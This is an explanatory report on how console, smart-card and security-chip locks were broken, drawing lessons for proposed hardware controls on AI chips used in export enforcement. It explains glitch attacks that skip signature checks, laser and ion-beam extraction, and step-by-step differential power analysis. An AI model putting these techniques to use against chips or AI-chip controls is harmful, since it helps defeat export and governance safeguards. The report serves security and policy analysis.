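# What the hacking of consoles, smart cards and copy protection says about controls built into AI chips

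## What does it mean to lock a device against its own owner?

Many electronic products contain a lock that restricts what their owner can do with them. A games console runs only the games its manufacturer has approved. A satellite-television decoder unscrambles only the channels on the customer's subscription, and some printers accept only the manufacturer's own ink cartridges. Companies have sold such products in large numbers since the late 1980s, and customers, hobbyists, rival firms and criminals have unlocked them for about as long. Policy researchers now propose similar locks for the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), so that a government or a manufacturer could limit who uses the chips and for what. The history of the older locks is the closest available evidence of how well the new ones would work.

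Manufacturers lock consoles mostly for financial reasons. They often sell the machine for less than it costs to make and recover the money on games, as the firmware company 3mdeb explained in *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), so a console that plays copied games remains a loss. On its first Xbox, Microsoft relied on a single security system to stop copied games, unlicensed software and the free operating system Linux, according to Steil's *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*. People with different aims therefore had a reason to attack the same lock.

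### The owner as attacker

In textbook cryptography, a sender and a receiver want to keep an eavesdropper out. In a locked device, the receiver and the eavesdropper are the same person. A satellite TV company, for example, has to put a working key in the subscriber's home to decrypt the picture, but it also has to keep that key secret from the subscriber.

Tony Chen presented the security design of Microsoft's later Xbox One console in 2019. According to 3mdeb's account of the talk, he said that PC security engineers can treat the owner as the good party and protect them from strangers, whereas on the Xbox the owner is the threat. *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018) includes an old Microsoft rule of thumb that a computer is no longer yours once a bad guy has unrestricted physical access to it. By that rule, a console stops being the manufacturer's on the day it is sold, because the buyer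 then has that access.

*Breaking Up Is Hard To Do* (Schneier and Shostack, 1999) examines the security of smart cards, the plastic cards with an embedded chip that banks and pay-TV companies issue. One person usually owns a desktop computer, its data and its screen, but a smart card splits these roles among parties who may be hostile to one another. For example, a bank owns the balance on a stored-value card, but the customer carries the card and could create money by altering the balance. The customer can also experiment on the card in a laboratory and destroy as many cards as it takes to learn how they work. Unlike a thief, the customer doesn't have to finish before someone reports the card missing.

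Schneier and Shostack preferred to remove the conflict with the device's owner rather than harden the chip. For example, a phone card can hold only an account number while the phone company keeps the balance on its own computers, which leaves the cardholder little to attack. A console maker can move less off the device if the console has to play games offline.

The critical question in *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) is whether an opponent can get unsupervised access to the device. Banks kept the machines that process customers' PINs in watched computer rooms, so fairly simple defences were enough. Pay-TV companies posted their cards to customers, so an opponent could study a card in private and order more. Spare copies help because some methods of studying a chip destroy it. A Cambridge team reconstructed the circuits of Intel's 80386 processor in two weeks, and usually needed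 about six copies of a chip to get the result right.

How far the owner gets also depends on skill and money. IBM engineers sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations. The scheme is still in use, although Anderson (2020), in the *Tamper Resistance* chapter of *Security Engineering*, observed that outsiders can now rent equipment that once only funded organisations had. Expectations of stopping funded organisations were low from the start. A senior official at a military agency told Anderson and Kuhn that nobody can keep a chip's contents from a capable, motivated opponent, and that a designer can at most impose "cost and delay". If that is right, the useful questions about any lock are how much it would cost to break and how long that would take.

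### Keys, hashes and signatures

Nearly all of these locks use the same three cryptographic tools. The first is the symmetric key, a secret number used both to encrypt and to decrypt data. Symmetric encryption is fast, and a 128-bit key has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, far too many to try. But a device that decrypts with a symmetric key has to contain that key.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, or hash, typically 256 bits long. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash as the first. Computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone can do it.

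A digital signature uses two related keys. The manufacturer keeps the private key and uses it to compute a signature *s* from the hash of a program: *s* = Sign(private key, *H*(program)). Each device holds only the public key, and runs the program if Verify(public key, *H*(program), *s*) returns true. An owner who reads the public key out of the device cannot use it to sign programs. To run a program the manufacturer has not signed, the owner would have to steal the private key from the manufacturer, find a mistake in the checking code, or disturb the chip so that it skips the check.

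### From power-on to a running game

*Keeping Secrets in Hardware* (Huang, 2002) describes how the first Xbox starts up. The first code a device runs is its boot ROM, which the manufacturer fixes in silicon and cannot update. The Xbox's boot ROM is 512 bytes of code inside one of the console's support chips. It sets up the other chips, then uses a 128-bit symmetric key to decrypt the next program, the bootloader, from an ordinary memory chip. If a particular 32-bit number appears near the end of the decrypted code, the processor runs the bootloader. The bootloader decrypts and verifies the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel checks Microsoft's signature on each game.

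Secure boot is a start-up sequence in which each stage checks the signature of the next before running it. The root of trust is the part that every later check depends on. It was weak on the first Xbox, which used a 32-bit number to check only that decryption had worked. Every Xbox contained the same key, and anyone who learned it could write a bootloader that the console would run. Huang thought the 512-byte boot ROM had no room for anything better, and recommended a larger one with a signature check.

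The Xbox One, which Microsoft launched in 2013, had a separate security processor with its own boot ROM. The processor recorded a hash of each stage as the console started, and each key was available only during the stage that needed it. The design also used fuses, tiny links on the chip that can change state only once. Fuses can store a key, as they do in recent iPhones. They can also record the oldest software version a device may run, which stops an owner from reinstalling an older version with a known flaw. After a break, Microsoft could replace the layers of software above the boot ROM, a property called renewability. The abstract for *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), a talk at the reverse-engineering conference RE//verse, pointed out that the boot ROM itself could not be replaced. A mistake there therefore stays in every unit already sold.

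Memory needs protection too. The owner can attach a circuit that imitates the disk or the memory chips, so Microsoft's designers trusted nothing outside the processor. The processor decrypted a game and re-encrypted it with a different key before writing it to working memory.

Encryption of this kind hides data but does not necessarily stop an owner from replacing it. Kuhn exploited this weakness in the DS5002FP, a Dallas Semiconductor security processor that encrypted its external memory one byte at a time. A European signals agency had described the product line as the most secure on general sale. Kuhn fed the chip guesses at encrypted instructions, more than 300 a second, and watched its output pins. The first two bytes had 65,536 possible values, so a complete search took under four minutes. Once he found an instruction that sent the following byte to the pins, he tried all 256 values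 of that byte, which gave him a table of the encryption at that byte's address. After repeating this for neighbouring addresses, he could encrypt a short program of his own that made the chip output its entire memory. The work took less than three months in a student laboratory, with about $300 of special equipment.

The last step, attestation, happens over a network. A device sends a signed statement about what it is and what software it runs, and a server compares the statement with a list of approved versions before providing a service. Many multiplayer games now use a security chip in the player's PC to keep cheats out, and Google checks chips in its data centres remotely, as the Washington think tank CNAS noted in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). The owner has no physical access to the server but does have the device that holds the signing key, and someone who extracts that key can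 sign false statements.

### One unit or all of them

A class break is an attack that, once someone has found it, works on every unit of a product with little extra effort. Schneier (2016), in *Class Breaks*, explains the idea by comparing mechanical locks with the electronic locks in hotels. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and the burglar has to start again at the next door. With the electronic locks, one design flaw may let an attacker make a card that opens every room, and once the method is published, anyone can use it. A per-device attack, like lock picking, takes new labour and risk for each unit.

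The iPhone 5c could be attacked either one phone at a time or through a flaw it shared with other phones. In 2016, when the FBI was demanding Apple's help to unlock one, Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University showed another way to unlock it. He removed the phone's memory chip, copied it, made about half a dozen guesses at the PIN, restored the original contents and guessed again. An attacker would have to repeat the soldering for each phone. The flaw known as Checkm8 was in the iPhone's boot ROM, so every phone with that ROM had it.

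Where the manufacturer puts its secrets affects which kind of attack is possible. Pay-TV cards often held a global secret, a key shared by many devices, and Anderson noted that a single compromise let pirates make counterfeit cards in quantity. Breaking a bank card, by contrast, gives access to one account. With a global secret, even a slow, destructive extraction can lead to a class break, which defeats a whole class of devices, because the attacker has to succeed only once. Giving each device its own key prevents this, but other class breaks remain possible because the devices still share a design and its mistakes. Anderson and Kuhn thought public-key methods could help somewhat by reducing the global secrets to a few signing keys that a company can guard closely.

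Films and music are harder to protect than devices. Four Microsoft researchers argued in 2002 that a single unprotected copy on a file-sharing network is enough to defeat copy protection. CITP's *DarkNet* (2002), a post on a Princeton technology-policy blog, called this model "break once, infringe anywhere". For films and music, a per-device attack therefore does as much damage as a class break, whereas unlocking one console leaves other consoles locked.

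### Four meanings of "broken"

A report that a product has been "hacked" can mean any of four events, which may be years apart. One is a laboratory demonstration, in which a skilled person shows that some part of the protection can fail, perhaps on only one unit and without publishing the method. In November 2021, the hacking group Fail0verflow reported that it had obtained root keys for Sony's PlayStation 5 (Schneier, 2021, *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5*). The keys decrypted the console's internal software, which makes it easier to look for flaws, but the keys alone did not let owners run copied games.

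A first public break is the earliest published defeat of a product's main protection. The Xbox One's came in March 2026, more than twelve years after the console went on sale, when Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack on the boot ROM that used two precisely timed disturbances of the processor's voltage. *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026) called it "an impressive feat". First public breaks are the most practical measure of how long a lock survived because they usually leave a dated record, although someone may have broken the lock earlier and kept it secret.

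The third event is the arrival of a cheap product, such as a forged card or an add-on chip, that repeats the break for customers who lack the skill to do it themselves. This is the event Microsoft set out to prevent. According to 3mdeb, it aimed to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600. In the abstract of another 2019 talk, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen stated that nobody had cracked the Xbox One for piracy or cheating. But according to 3mdeb's second-hand account, Chen also described people who bought several consoles, stripped the chip layer by layer and worked out where to drill to defeat its protections. Both can be true, because an attack that needs a chip laboratory for each console is no use to someone who wants free games.

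Widespread use, the fourth event, depends on demand and law as well as engineering. Canada did not outlaw the sale of forged pay-TV cards until 2002, so until then sellers there could trade openly. Anderson credited much of the industry's later recovery to legal action against pirates, and some to more complex cards.

### The proposal for AI chips

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into an AI chip or its enclosure that reports on, limits or disables the chip's use. In the version that CNAS outlined, a security module on each data-centre chip would block it from operating without valid, up-to-date software and, where the rules require one, a licence that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. Attestation would let the chip's user prove facts about a computation, such as its size, without handing over the data. In the near term, these mechanisms would mainly be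 used to enforce export controls. Past locks are relevant because the mechanisms would rely on much the same parts, and because the holder of a smuggled chip, like the owner of a console, has the device in hand, possibly some spares, and a reason to defeat the lock. CNAS itself warned that commercial versions of the technology are not typically designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate protection. The comparison is loose because a government trying to evade the controls would have far more money than a console hobbyist, and because inspectors might be able to visit a data centre, whereas console companies could not inspect their customers' homes. Arms control provides a precedent for inspection. Anderson and Kuhn knew of only one kind of package designed to withstand a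 funded organisation with unsupervised access, which was sensors for verifying arms treaties. The sensors for the nuclear test ban sat in steel tubes under concrete, backed by surprise inspections, and were designed only to detect tampering.

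## How do attackers get inside a chip they physically hold?

In 1991, alongside a new security module for banks, IBM published a scheme that sorts attackers into three classes. Clever outsiders (class I) know little about the system's design, have moderately good equipment and usually exploit an existing weakness. Knowledgeable insiders (class II) have specialist training and laboratory instruments. Funded organisations (class III) can assemble teams, develop new attacks and recruit insiders. Anderson's chapter *Tamper Resistance* matched products to these classes: an ordinary microcontroller (a small computer on a single chip) should stop class I attackers, while IBM designed its later 4758 module to stop class III. A product's reputation was a poor guide to which class it could resist, as Kuhn's class I attack on the Dallas chip, supposedly the most secure on general sale, showed.

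*Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (Kömmerling and Kuhn, 1999) separates invasive attacks, which take hours or weeks in a laboratory and destroy the chip's packaging, from non-invasive attacks, which leave the chip unharmed. Once attackers have prepared a non-invasive attack for one type of card, they can usually repeat it on another card of that type within seconds. Pay-TV pirates often started with invasive attacks and used what they learned to develop non-invasive ones. An expensive laboratory attack on one chip can therefore be the first step toward a class break.

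*Attacking smartcards*, a set of lecture slides from Radboud University, gives rough costs of $50 for an attack on a card's software or protocol, $5,000 for glitching and $100,000 for physical attacks.

### Reading the wires between chips

The circuit board is usually the cheapest place to start. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2025), in *SoK*, estimated that the features an attacker must manipulate on a board are between a hundred and a million times larger than those on a chip. The signals are also easier to interpret, because a board has at most thousands of components, while a chip may have more than a billion transistors. An attacker can solder wires to the tracks between a processor and its memory and record the data that passes between them, or remove the memory chip and copy it. Either method reveals any program or key that crosses the board unencrypted, without destroying the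 processor. Kuhn's $300 attack on the Dallas chip was of this kind.

Some early attacks needed only sticky tape. Smart cards at the time received the higher voltage needed to change their memory through a separate contact. On some payphone cards, covering that contact with tape stopped the card from deducting units, so calls were free. Manufacturers responded by generating the voltage inside the chip.

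A processor that encrypts and authenticates everything it sends across the board defeats most attacks of this kind. The attacker then has to interfere with the processor itself.

### Voltage and clock glitches

A processor works in steps set by a clock signal. During each step, signals travel through the logic, and at the end small storage circuits called flip-flops record the results. If the next clock pulse comes too early, some flip-flops record their inputs before the new signals arrive. A brief change in the supply voltage can also cause errors by shifting the level at which a circuit distinguishes a 0 from a 1. The processor may then carry out the wrong instruction. Anderson and Kuhn noted in *Tamper Resistance* that nobody can predict which glitch will produce which error in a given chip, but that a systematic search is fairly simple.

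They gave the example of a card that sends a reply one byte at a time. After each byte, the card subtracts one from a counter, and it stops when the counter reaches zero. A glitch that spoils the subtraction or the check for zero makes the card keep sending the rest of its memory, possibly including the keys. In *Improved DFA*, a note circulated in November 1996, Anderson and Kuhn argued that faulty instructions were also a much more powerful way to attack many encryption algorithms than the random bit errors other researchers had considered. For example, a glitch that ends a loop early can reduce a cipher with many rounds to a single round, which is easy to break.

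A fault can also expose a private key. Many chips compute signatures with RSA, a widely used scheme, in two halves, one for each of two secret prime numbers, *q* and *r*. Only their product, *N* = *qr*, is public. If a fault spoils the *r* half of the signature on a message *m*, the faulty signature *s*′ still satisfies *s*′<sup>*e*</sup> ≡ *m* modulo *q*, where *e* is the public exponent, but not modulo *r*. So *q* divides *s*′<sup>*e*</sup> − *m* and *r* does not, which means the greatest common divisor of *s*′<sup>*e*</sup> − *m* and *N* is *q*. One faulty signature is therefore enough to recover the key. Careful programmers make the chip check each signature before releasing it.

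Glitching has never required elaborate equipment. In 1999 an attacker could usually disguise the equipment as a normal card reader. *Glitching the Raspberry Pico with a Raspberry Pico*, more recent work by the hobbyist mkesenheimer, uses one inexpensive hobby board to attack another.

### How a glitch defeats a signature check

A much simplified secure boot program has four lines:

```
1  h  = hash(program)
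2  ok = verify(public_key, h, signature)
3  if ok is false, halt
4  run(program)
```

The attacker puts an unsigned program in the device's memory and switches the device on. Line 2 correctly returns false. Just as the processor reaches line 3, the attacker drops the supply voltage for a fraction of a microsecond. If the processor skips the instruction to halt, it goes on to line 4 and runs the unsigned program, even though the attacker has not broken the signature scheme or learned any key.

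Most attempts fail because the glitch is either too weak to have an effect or so strong that it crashes the chip, so the attacker has a computer restart the device and try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the first success takes 1/*p* attempts on average. If one attempt in 1,000 works and the device can restart every second, the attack takes about 17 minutes on average. To be 99% sure of success, the attacker needs about 4.6/*p* attempts, which would take about 77 minutes. A low success rate is therefore little protection if the device allows unlimited restarts.

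Redundant checks help more. If the attacker has to skip two independent checks during the same start-up, the success rate falls to *p*<sup>2</sup>, and the average time in this example rises from 17 minutes to nearly 12 days. A third check would raise it to about 32 years. Random delays also help. If the critical instruction can fall at any of 100 equally likely moments, skipping a single check takes about 28 hours on average. But extra checks help much less when *p* is high. An attacker who can skip each check one time in ten needs only 100 attempts, on average, to skip two of them.

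The attacker first has to find the right moment and strength for the glitch, which can take months. They can do this on a spare unit, and the results are useful against every device with the same design.

### Electromagnetic pulses and lasers

Electromagnetic fault injection disturbs a small area of the chip, rather than the whole chip as a voltage glitch does, by sending a high-voltage pulse through a tiny coil held just above the package. The attacker doesn't need to open the package, and the chip normally survives. Kömmerling and Kuhn suggested an early form of this attack on smart cards in 1999, using two needles on the card's surface and spikes of a few hundred volts, but they had not yet explored it fully.

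Light can be more precise. In 2002 Skorobogatov and Anderson mounted a photographic flashgun on a microscope and caused temporary faults in selected transistors. Light frees electric charge in silicon, which makes a transistor conduct when it should be off. Using a laser instead, an attacker could flip the circuit that records whether a microcontroller's memory is locked. Later that year Skorobogatov read a chip's memory by scanning a laser across it and measuring the chip's power use. This worked because light increases the current only in transistors that are not already conducting. The Cambridge team called these attacks semi-invasive because the attacker removes the packaging but leaves the glass-like layer over the circuit intact and the chip working.

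Layers of metal wiring now cover most of a chip's front, so attackers shine an infrared laser through the back, because silicon is transparent to infrared light. On chips with features below 65 nanometres, they first have to thin the silicon to a few thousandths of a millimetre. The laser spot is about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, far larger than a modern transistor, yet researchers have caused single faults in chips with 28-nanometre features.

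The price of laser equipment has fallen further than that of any other tool in this section. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers hope to democratize laser based processor hacking* put a commercial laser station at up to $150,000, an effective low-budget one at $10,000, and the RayV Lite, an open-source design, at about $500. The RayV Lite's makers said in NetSPI's *Pew Pew, Precisely* that they wanted to correct the belief that only governments and large companies could carry out such attacks. *Fraktal Unveils a Low-Cost Open Source Raspberry Pi Pico-Powered Laser Fault Injection Rig* described another design that costs less than €500 to build. Using these rigs still takes skill, but many more people can now afford the equipment to learn it.

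Even chips designed for security have sometimes lacked protection against attacks that use light. The ATECC508A, a secure memory chip that held the private key in a Bitcoin wallet, had voltage-glitch sensors, a metal shield and its own internal clock, but no laser countermeasures, so Hériveaux attacked it with a laser in *Black-box Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Memory*. A later model of the wallet used a different secure chip, which Abdellatif and Hériveaux attacked with two laser faults in *DeepCover DS28C36*.

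### Opening the package and probing the circuit

Decapping means removing a chip's package to expose the silicon. Anderson and Kuhn dissolved the resin around smart-card chips with strong nitric acid, using supplies that cost $30 at a pharmacy. The chips still worked afterwards, and their memories were intact. An attacker can photograph the exposed chip to see how its circuits connect, but seeing the lower layers requires stripping away the upper ones, which destroys that copy of the chip. The same method reveals the contents of some kinds of ROM. Anderson reported that Chinese firms now charge about 30 cents per logic gate to reconstruct a circuit, so a complete simulation of a typical smart-card chip with 100,000 gates costs about $30,000.

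To read keys from a working chip, attackers touched its internal wires with microprobes, tungsten hairs that taper to less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. They usually probed the bus, the wires that carry data between the memory and the processor. A smart card's bus had more than 20 lines, but an attacker with only two to four probes could repeat the same transaction and combine the recordings. Kömmerling's shortcut was to damage the circuit that interprets instructions, so that the processor could no longer jump from one part of a program to another. It then stepped through its whole memory in order, and the contents appeared on the bus.

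In 1999 a complete probing station cost tens of thousands of dollars, or less than $10,000 with second-hand parts. In 2012, *Low Cost Chip Microprobing*, by Dexter and Nohl, listed an old microscope, a positioner and other parts for about €2,400 in total. But Anderson noted that mechanical probing became steadily harder as circuit features shrank, which is one reason attackers turned to lasers and particle beams.

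### Reading and rewiring chips with particle beams

Some methods read memory cells without using the chip's own circuits. Flash memory stores a bit as the presence or absence of a few hundred electrons. *Direct charge measurement in Floating Gate transistors of Flash EEPROM* (Courbon, Skorobogatov and Woods, 2016) showed that a scanning electron microscope could distinguish the two states. According to Anderson, the technique can recover the full 256 kilobytes from a typical security chip with perhaps half a dozen wrong bits.

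Many chips store their keys in antifuses. An antifuse is an insulating gap that a high voltage can permanently turn into a conductor. The gap is too thin for an ordinary electron microscope to show whether it has broken down, and one vendor called reading such memory "virtually impossible". Earlier methods read only one or a few cells at a time. Cutting out and imaging the cells would have cost over half a million dollars for a 256-bit key. Measuring each cell's resistance with very fine probes was far cheaper for a single key, but too slow for a whole memory. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025), in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, found a way to read many cells at once. They polished a chip down to its lowest wiring and scanned it with a focused ion beam. The beam deposits charge, which drains away through cells that hold a 1 and builds up on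 cells that hold a 0, so the two look different in the image.

Their method takes a day of preparation and a few hours of beam time, and destroys the chip. A university charged commercial users $200 an hour for the machine and $165 for an operator, so the beam time would cost perhaps $1,000 to $2,000. The researchers needed two test chips and three days to work out how the memory was arranged, but after that they needed only one copy of the target. The method shows whether either of two neighbouring cells holds a 1, but not which one, so it recovers a key completely only if the neighbouring cells are empty.

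FIB machines can also rewire a chip. At high current the beam cuts wires, and with a suitable gas it deposits metal or insulation. A typical attack on a smart card disconnected most of the processor and left only the memory and a counter that stepped through its addresses, so a single probe could read everything. The edits are permanent, but the parts the attacker needs keep working. Anderson and Kuhn put the price of a machine at several million dollars in 1996, Kömmerling and Kuhn put it below half a million in 1999, and Zonenberg and colleagues still put it at several hundred thousand in 2025. Hourly rental has stayed at roughly $100 to $400 since 1999. The number of places that rent out machines and the number of people who know how to use them have changed more.

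### What defences cost the attacker

Sensors that detect an abnormal voltage, clock or temperature force an attacker to find a disturbance too fast or too local to trigger them. Designers cannot make the sensors very sensitive, because normal use would set them off. One family of smart cards had a circuit to detect a slow clock, but the signal from card readers fluctuated so much at power-on that the operating system ignored the alarm, and few application programmers switched it back on.

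Lockstep designs use two processors to do the work of one. Both run the same program, and the chip halts if their results differ, so an attacker has to cause the same error in both. Kömmerling and Kuhn recommended a randomised clock, which makes it harder to predict when a given step will run. After 1,000 outside clock pulses, their processor would almost certainly have completed between 200 and 300 steps, but by their formula the most likely number has a probability of only about 5%. An attacker aiming at a particular step would need roughly 20 times as many attempts, though the chip would run at a quarter of the outside clock's speed. They warned that adding a few delays at selected points would not be enough, because an attacker can often follow the program's progress from the chip's power consumption.

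To prevent probing, manufacturers covered chips with a mesh of fine wires that triggers an alarm if an attacker cuts it. The mesh made probing by hand much harder and pushed attackers towards focused ion beam (FIB) machines, which can drill between the wires. In one early design, part of the bus extended beyond the edge of the mesh, leaving it unprotected. In others, a broken mesh only set a warning flag, and software was supposed to respond by erasing the keys, but attackers commonly disabled the software first.

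A more basic problem is that smart cards contain no battery, so an attacker can disable the mesh while the card is off. Larger security modules have continuous power and can erase their keys as soon as someone cuts into the enclosure. Anderson and his students worked on IBM's 4758 between 2000 and 2005 and never found a way through its hardware, although they extracted keys through flaws in its software. Shipping a module can trigger its defences by accident. The 4758's successors and rivals have to detect freezing, because cold memory chips retain their contents without power, but an aircraft hold can reach −40°C. Modules that Anderson's team bought on eBay had erased themselves before they arrived.

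Anderson's estimate of how hard it is to attack a single chip changed with each edition of his textbook. In 2001 he knew of no technology that would protect a smart card from a skilled and determined attacker. In the second edition, in 2007, he thought an attack could take a year, cost over a million dollars and might still fail. By 2019 test equipment had improved faster than the chips, and he expected the cost of cloning a card to fall to tens of thousands of dollars and perhaps to thousands.

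### The RP2350 challenge

A recent competition came close to a controlled test of these defences. In August 2024 the British company Raspberry Pi released the RP2350, a low-cost microcontroller. The conference abstract *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches* described it as one of the first generally available microcontrollers with active defences against fault injection. The chip had glitch detectors and a redundancy coprocessor that inserted random delays and checked that the start-up program had run in the right order. Raspberry Pi stored a 128-bit secret in the chip's antifuse memory, locked the memory, enabled secure boot and offered $10,000 to the first person to extract the secret. According to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), the organisers also made a test board that gave easy access to the power and clock lines.

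Nobody claimed the prize in the first month, and Raspberry Pi doubled it to $20,000 and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Zonenberg's team, from the security company IOActive, sent in its method by September, within two months of the launch. In January 2025, Raspberry Pi announced four valid entries in *Security through transparency* and awarded each the full prize. Hextree, which Raspberry Pi had commissioned to test the chip, found a fifth attack. The table follows the equipment list in Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *USENIX WOOT’25 Artifact Appendix*.

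| Attacker | What the attack did | Equipment | Permanent change to the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Corrupted the security settings at power-on | Voltage glitching | Yes |
| Marius Muench | Skipped an instruction, so that unsigned code ran | Voltage glitching | No |
| Kévin Courdesses | Redirected the signature check to a different, validly signed program | Laser | Yes |
| Hextree | Caused two faults that left the secret memory unlocked | Electromagnetic pulses | No |
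| IOActive | Imaged the stored bits | Focused ion beam | Yes; destroys it |

Several of the attacks worked because a defence contained a mistake or covered only part of the chip. To detect power faults, the RP2350 read a known value just before reading its security settings. Cullen cut the memory's power immediately after that read, and the memory kept returning the known value instead of the settings. That value happened to switch on a pair of disabled processor cores and allow debugging, which exposed the secret. Muench attacked a restart command. Raspberry Pi had hardened the code that received the command, but the next function relied on its inputs being safe. According to slides by Muench and colleagues, the company had also calibrated the glitch detectors for the chip's normal clock, while this code ran on a slower one. Muench said the project took several months and involved many dead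 ends.

Hextree's result is the most direct evidence on how much protection redundant checks add. Its attack needed two precisely timed faults during one start-up, yet it worked fairly reliably. The pulses were too localized to trigger the glitch detectors, and Hextree could track the random delays through a side channel. Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated how well its glitch detectors worked, how hard it was to cause several faults, and how much laser attacks cost.

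An attacker must physically hold the chip to carry out any of these five attacks, and must repeat the attack on every unit unless the units share a secret. Zonenberg and colleagues recommended a separate key for each device, or public-key methods that leave no valuable long-term secret on the chip.

According to Muench and colleagues, later revisions of the chip blocked all four fault attacks. Owners of the original version could block only two of them, by changing settings. Raspberry Pi's second challenge, on power analysis, opened in July 2025. It had no winner after almost six months, so the company made it easier by removing one of the protections, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026).

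## How does power consumption reveal a key, and did smart-card makers stop it?

In power analysis, the subject of Raspberry Pi's second challenge, an attacker measures how much current a chip draws while it uses a key, then calculates the key from the measurements. The attack needs no glitch and leaves the chip undamaged. Current, timing and radiation are examples of side channels, ways for information to leak other than through the intended output. In 1999, Kocher, Jaffe and Jun set out power analysis in *Differential Power Analysis* and reported extracting keys from almost 50 products. A suitable measuring instrument cost less than $400.

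A chip's current reveals information about the data it is processing, because transistors draw more current when they switch and the data determines which ones switch. For example, adding the hexadecimal bytes A7 and B9 may switch more transistors than adding 01 and 00 (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011, *Introduction to differential power analysis*). To record the current, an attacker puts a small resistor in the chip's power or ground line and measures the voltage across it. The series of measurements from one cryptographic operation is called a trace. Sampling a one-millisecond operation five million times a second gives a trace of 5,000 points.

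### Reading a key from one trace

Simple power analysis means reading a key directly from a trace. It works when a program does visibly different things for a 0 and a 1 in the key. RSA decryption, for example, raises a number *c* to a secret power *d*. A common way to do this, called square-and-multiply, goes through the binary digits of *d* from left to right. For every digit the chip squares its running result, and if the digit is 1 it also multiplies by *c*. If *d* is 11, or 1011 in binary, the chip does the following:

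| Digit of *d* | Operations | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | square, multiply | *c* |
| 0 | square | *c*<sup>2</sup> |
| 1 | square, multiply | *c*<sup>5</sup> |
| 1 | square, multiply | *c*<sup>11</sup> |

On one device that Kocher and colleagues measured, multiplications drew more power than squarings. In the power trace, a key bit of 1 appeared as a low bump followed by a high one, and a 0 as a low bump alone, so anyone looking at the trace could write down the key.

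The remedy is to write programs whose sequence of steps does not depend on the key. In 1999 Kocher and colleagues thought this was usually fairly simple, although it could make some algorithms much slower. But even when a program always performs the same steps, the current varies slightly with the data it handles.

### Differential power analysis

Differential power analysis (DPA) finds these small variations by averaging many traces. The 1999 attack on the DES cipher guessed six bits of the key at a time. The version for AES, which replaced DES, guesses one byte at a time.

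AES starts by combining each byte of the message, *x*, with a byte of the key, *k*. It uses the operation XOR, written ⊕, which gives a 1 wherever two bits differ. The chip then looks up the result in a fixed public table called the S-box, which gives *S*[*x* ⊕ *k*]. The attacker knows *x* and the table but not *k*, which has only 256 possible values. The attack has five steps:

1. Record traces while the chip encrypts many different known messages with the same key.
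2. Guess a value for *k*.
3. For each trace, calculate *S*[*x* ⊕ *k*] and note its last bit.
4. Sort the traces into two groups according to that bit, average each group and subtract one average from the other.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other 255 values of *k*.

If the guess is right, the chip was handling a 1 in one group and a 0 in the other, so the averages differ at that moment. A wrong guess sorts the traces more or less at random, so the averages are nearly equal. The attacker doesn't need to know when the chip handles the byte, because subtracting the averages at every point in the trace produces a spike at that time.

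The table below shows a simplified version with eight invented power readings, all from the moment of the lookup. The predicted bits come from the real AES table. The correct key byte is 103, as in an experiment by Kocher and colleagues.

| Message byte | Power reading | Predicted bit if *k* = 103 | Predicted bit if *k* = 104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 116 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 119 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 115 | 1 | 0 |
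| 4 | 118 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 121 | 0 | 1 |
| 13 | 124 | 0 | 1 |

With the guess 103, the readings for a predicted 1 average 117 and those for a predicted 0 average 122, a difference of 5. With the guess 104, the averages are 120 and 119, a difference of 1.

The attacker then moves on to the next byte and reuses the same traces. A 128-bit key has 16 bytes, so the whole attack takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 tests instead of a search through 2<sup>128</sup> keys. In one case, Kocher and colleagues attacked an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits, while it performed 65,536 encryptions. Recording the data and finding the complete key took 125 seconds.

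### Why a weaker signal needs many more traces

Real measurements are much noisier than those in the toy example. In the smart-card experiment, the two averages were 116.9 and 121.9, but individual readings typically strayed about 10.7 units from the mean, so eight traces would have been far too few to show a difference of 5.

Averaging reduces the noise, but slowly. If *σ* is the typical spread of the readings and the attacker splits *m* traces into two equal groups, the random error in the difference is about 2*σ*/√*m*. With 100 traces, the error is about 2.1 units. A true difference of 5 is only 2.3 times that, and among 256 guesses and thousands of points in time, some wrong guess will probably produce a difference just as large by chance. With 450 traces, the error falls to about 1 unit, and the correct guess stands out.

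The same calculation works for any chip. The correlation *ρ* between the predicted bit and the measured power is roughly the difference in means divided by 2*σ*, which here is 0.235. The difference is therefore *ρ*√*m* times the random error. For the difference to be five times the error, the attacker needs

*m* ≈ 25/*ρ*<sup>2</sup>

The number of traces an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the square of the correlation. If a designer makes the signal ten times weaker, the attacker needs 100 times as many traces, or about 45,000 instead of 450.

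### Hiding, masking and changing the key

Hiding means making the signal smaller or the noise larger. Designers can choose operations that leak less, generate random noise, shuffle the order of operations or shield the chip. IBM's 4758 security module had solid aluminium shielding and a filter on its power supply, according to *Tamper Resistance*. IBM put the shielding inside the tamper-sensing mesh so that nobody could cut a slot in it to serve as an antenna. A plastic card has no room for such shielding. Kocher and colleagues pointed out that hiding never reduces the signal to zero, so an attacker with enough traces still succeeds. They were particularly wary of random delays, because an attacker can often realign the traces by computer.

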